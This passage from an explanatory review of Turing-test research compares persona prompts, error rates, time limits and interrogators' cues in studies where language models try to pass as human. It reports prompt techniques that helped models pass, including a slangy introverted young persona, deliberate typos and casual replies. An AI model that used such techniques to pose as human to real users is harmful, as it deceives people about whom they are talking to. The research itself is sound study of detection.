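Researchers could test which explanation is right by keeping a witness's manner the same and making it much worse at reasoning than almost any adult. If the first explanation is right, the witness should start to lose, and interrogators should start complaining about its reasoning. The witness should do about as well as before if the second is right.

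Jones and Bergen haven't run that experiment, but they have given the same prompt to stronger and weaker models. In the public study, the best prompt had a success rate of 50% with GPT-4 and 14% with GPT-3.5, though GPT-3.5 played only 28 games with it. In the controlled study, which used an adapted version of that prompt, the rates were 54% and 50%. Jones and Bergen predicted that GPT-4 would do better, but the difference was not significant. The controlled comparison favours the second explanation, and it is more trustworthy because Jones and Bergen assigned interrogators at random.

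ELIZA's results also partly support the idea that style counted for more than intelligence. GPT-4.5 without a persona was far more capable than ELIZA but did not do significantly better in either group of three-party players. Still, most interrogators caught ELIZA, often because it couldn't follow the conversation, which is a failure of understanding as well as manner. Style and intelligence may therefore both have mattered. A witness needs enough ability to keep up a conversation, but beyond that, extra ability may help much less than the right manner.

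Other research points the same way. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (September 2025 version), reports 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including conversation and image captioning. The AI systems' ability to imitate people correlated very little with conventional measures of performance. In conversation, the chatbot Blenderbot was slightly better at passing as human than the more capable ChatGPT-3.5. However, the judges saw only finished answers, so they could not probe a system's knowledge.

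*Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a Turing test for systems that speak aloud. None of the systems passed, and their main weaknesses were vocal delivery, emotional expression and persona rather than understanding. That fits the first explanation, since judges would turn to other flaws once the systems understood well enough.

### Changing the prompt

Interrogators' stated reasons may not be what decided their verdicts. An interrogator might choose a witness on a hunch, then look back through the chat for support and cite a typo. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, reanalysed Jones and Bergen's three-party transcripts and chose not to use the written explanations to judge what makes a witness humanlike. They found the explanations inconsistent in format and "very frequently incorrect".

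Experiments avoid this problem, because researchers can change how a witness behaves and see whether the verdicts change. In the three-party studies, the persona prompt raised the win rates of both models in both groups:

| Witness | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
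| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |

Both versions of the prompt explained the game and supplied recent news and facts the participants would have in common, such as the current psychology courses in the case of the students. The plain version added only that the model was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human. The persona version told it to be a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

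The two-party prompts used a similar persona. The character in the public study's best prompt had a terse style and eclectic tastes, was bad at maths and "kind of sassy", and found it funny to have to defend being human.

The rise from 36% to 73% with the persona prompt is the best evidence that presentation influenced verdicts, since the underlying model stayed the same. But the prompt changed style, personality and displayed knowledge together, so it's unclear which of them mattered, or whether they only worked in combination.

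Bergen also suggested that the difference shows the models have the ability to appear humanlike, "but maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take". A newer model seems to have the second ability too. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that human participants received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. In a three-party test in Finnish, 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

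Smaller experiments have tried to change one thing at a time. In the public study, Jones and Bergen varied how many spelling and grammar errors the prompt asked for:

| Prompt | Fewer errors | More errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Sardonic", second version | 20% of 90 games (none) | 24% of 90 games (few) |
| "TikTok", first version | 12% of 16 games (some) | 39% of 90 games (many) |
| "TikTok", second version | 35% of 57 games (few) | 50% of 854 games (some) |

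More errors went with a higher success rate in both comparisons, but the first difference could easily be due to chance and the second depends on just 16 games. The website's software also chose witnesses more often if they had done well, so a prompt with an unlucky start would get few further games in which to recover. This could exaggerate the gaps. The rest of the prompt clearly mattered, since the success rate with "some" errors was 12% in one version and 50% in the other.

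León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues describe a Mexican experiment on personality in *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (2024). They adapted one of Jones and Bergen's prompts into Mexican Spanish and made three GPT-4o characters with different levels of agreeableness, a personality trait that includes kindness and trust. Each of 102 students spent five minutes with each character. The students judged the disagreeable character human 52% of the time, the neutral one 57% and the agreeable one 64%.

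León-Domínguez and colleagues present this as evidence that agreeableness makes an AI seem human, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.233). The students did favour the agreeable character when asked which of the three seemed most human, with 49 votes against 30 for the disagreeable one and 23 for the neutral one. However, the agreeable character's published settings were not consistently agreeable, as they gave it four out of five for finding fault with others and for being cold and aloof. There were also no human witnesses, so the experiment can't show whether agreeableness would help a machine beat a real person.

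Hasan and colleagues turned 16 conversational traits into a score and trained models to increase it. When people chatted with two AI systems side by side, they more often chose a model trained this way as the more humanlike, although its performance on other benchmarks stayed largely the same. This is good evidence that conversational style can affect judgments without a gain in general ability, though people were comparing two machines rather than trying to identify a human.

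### The "cheap tricks" objection

If slang and a personality can double a model's win rate, the model may be passing only through superficial tricks. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) raise this suspicion about the persona in the controlled study. They compare it to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in a 2014 competition. That pose may have made judges more forgiving of the chatbot's limitations.

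Jones and Bergen accept that interrogators' focus on style partly supports the objection. They reply that a machine in a three-party test must seem more human than half of the real people it competes against. They conclude that a model can't succeed through tricks alone, though it might fail for superficial reasons.

A model could beat most human witnesses just by typing in lowercase. Suppose every interrogator picks whichever witness types in lowercase, and chooses at random if both do. If the model always types in lowercase but only 30% of the human witnesses do, it wins every game against the other 70% and half of its games against the 30%, for a win rate of 85%.

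The reply would be stronger if the human witnesses had been trying equally hard to match what interrogators expect. They had to convince the interrogator that they were human, but nobody told them which behaviour would work. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, chose the model's persona after trying five prompts and seven language models. They acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if the witnesses had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

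The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 41 percentage points among students, who were 21 on average, and by 33 among Prolific workers, who were 39 on average. If the persona's youth had been an unfair advantage over the older Prolific workers, it should have helped less against the students.

The three-party format addresses one kind of gullibility, since an interrogator who thinks everyone is human still has to choose between the witnesses. The persona prompt also can't fully explain GPT-4.5's success. LLaMa had the same prompt and scored 17 points lower, so how well a model carries out the role must matter too.

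### More time and stricter tests

Another objection is that the interrogators had little reason to ask hard questions. A typical conversation in the five-minute three-party games had eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator, so asking a logic puzzle would use about a quarter of the interrogator's messages. Jones and Bergen suggest that future studies could offer incentives to see whether higher stakes make people more discerning.

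Lack of pay doesn't seem to have discouraged knowledge questions, which ranked higher among the public study's unpaid volunteers than in the three-party studies. Expertise may matter more than pay, since in Zhang and colleagues' language tasks, 33 AI experts were better than other judges at recognising AI-generated answers.

Temtsin and colleagues argue that the five-minute limit is based on a misreading of Turing and discourages interrogators from examining witnesses further. They ran a three-party test of GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, which lasted about 14 minutes on average. The benchmark was Turing's other version of the game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Interrogators were right in only 43% of those games.

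These interrogators weren't experts either, since Temtsin and colleagues had excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments. The interrogators may have succeeded more because of the prompt than because of the extra time. The prompt instructed the model to make frequent grammatical errors but also to "answer in formal language", and interrogators elsewhere took formality as a sign of AI. Longer games were no more likely to end in a correct verdict, but this is weak evidence about time limits because interrogators could stop whenever they felt sure. Temtsin and colleagues also asked interrogators to explain their decisions but report no analysis of the answers.

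Jones and Bergen tested the time limit more directly with their 15-minute experiment, in which 205 Prolific workers played 396 games and couldn't end them early. GPT-5 with the persona prompt won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 with the same prompt won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

More time was therefore not enough for ordinary interrogators to spot a model with a good persona. But Jones and Bergen report no strategies or reasons for these games in the main text of the article, so it is unclear whether people used the extra ten minutes for harder questions or more small talk.

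Judges had even more time in the Finnish experiment, where games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. After each question and pair of answers, the judge said which respondent was human and why. Segersven and Henttonen classified the main basis of each of the 178 judgments. The most common was evidence of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and emotions (41%), followed by language (33%) and known features or limits of AI models (14%). The scheme has no separate category for knowledge and reasoning, so these figures can't show how often judges tested either, but judges clearly still relied on style in long games.

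### Whether the cues were any good

Interrogators may rely on style but misjudge what it indicates. Hasan and colleagues analysed 557 of the three-party games, excluding those with very short conversations. They had GPT-5 suggest traits that distinguished human from AI witnesses, then calculated how strongly each trait pointed to a real person. The best signs of a human were brief, casual replies without too much explanation, followed by small typos and uneven punctuation. With the other traits held constant, slang, playful humour and niche cultural references pointed slightly towards AI.

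A formula based on 16 of these traits correctly classified witnesses as human or AI 77% of the time, while interrogators were right in 55% of the same games. The transcripts therefore contained useful evidence about style that interrogators missed or misread. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) similarly reports that some features of the conversations, including how conversational they were, were strongly associated with AI but only weakly influenced people's judgments.

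In the Finnish test, judgments based on language were wrong more often than right. Those based on a personal self or on the known features of AI models were right more often than wrong, although the result for AI features fell just short of statistical significance. Segersven and Henttonen trace many of the errors to colloquial Finnish, which judges took as a sign of a human writer. In one example, respondents were asked what advice they would give their 10-year-old selves, and the judge cited a missing comma and a colloquial word form, translated as "gonna".

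Even this doesn't prove that slang caused the mistakes, because a judge who picked the machine for another reason could still have pointed to its slang afterwards.
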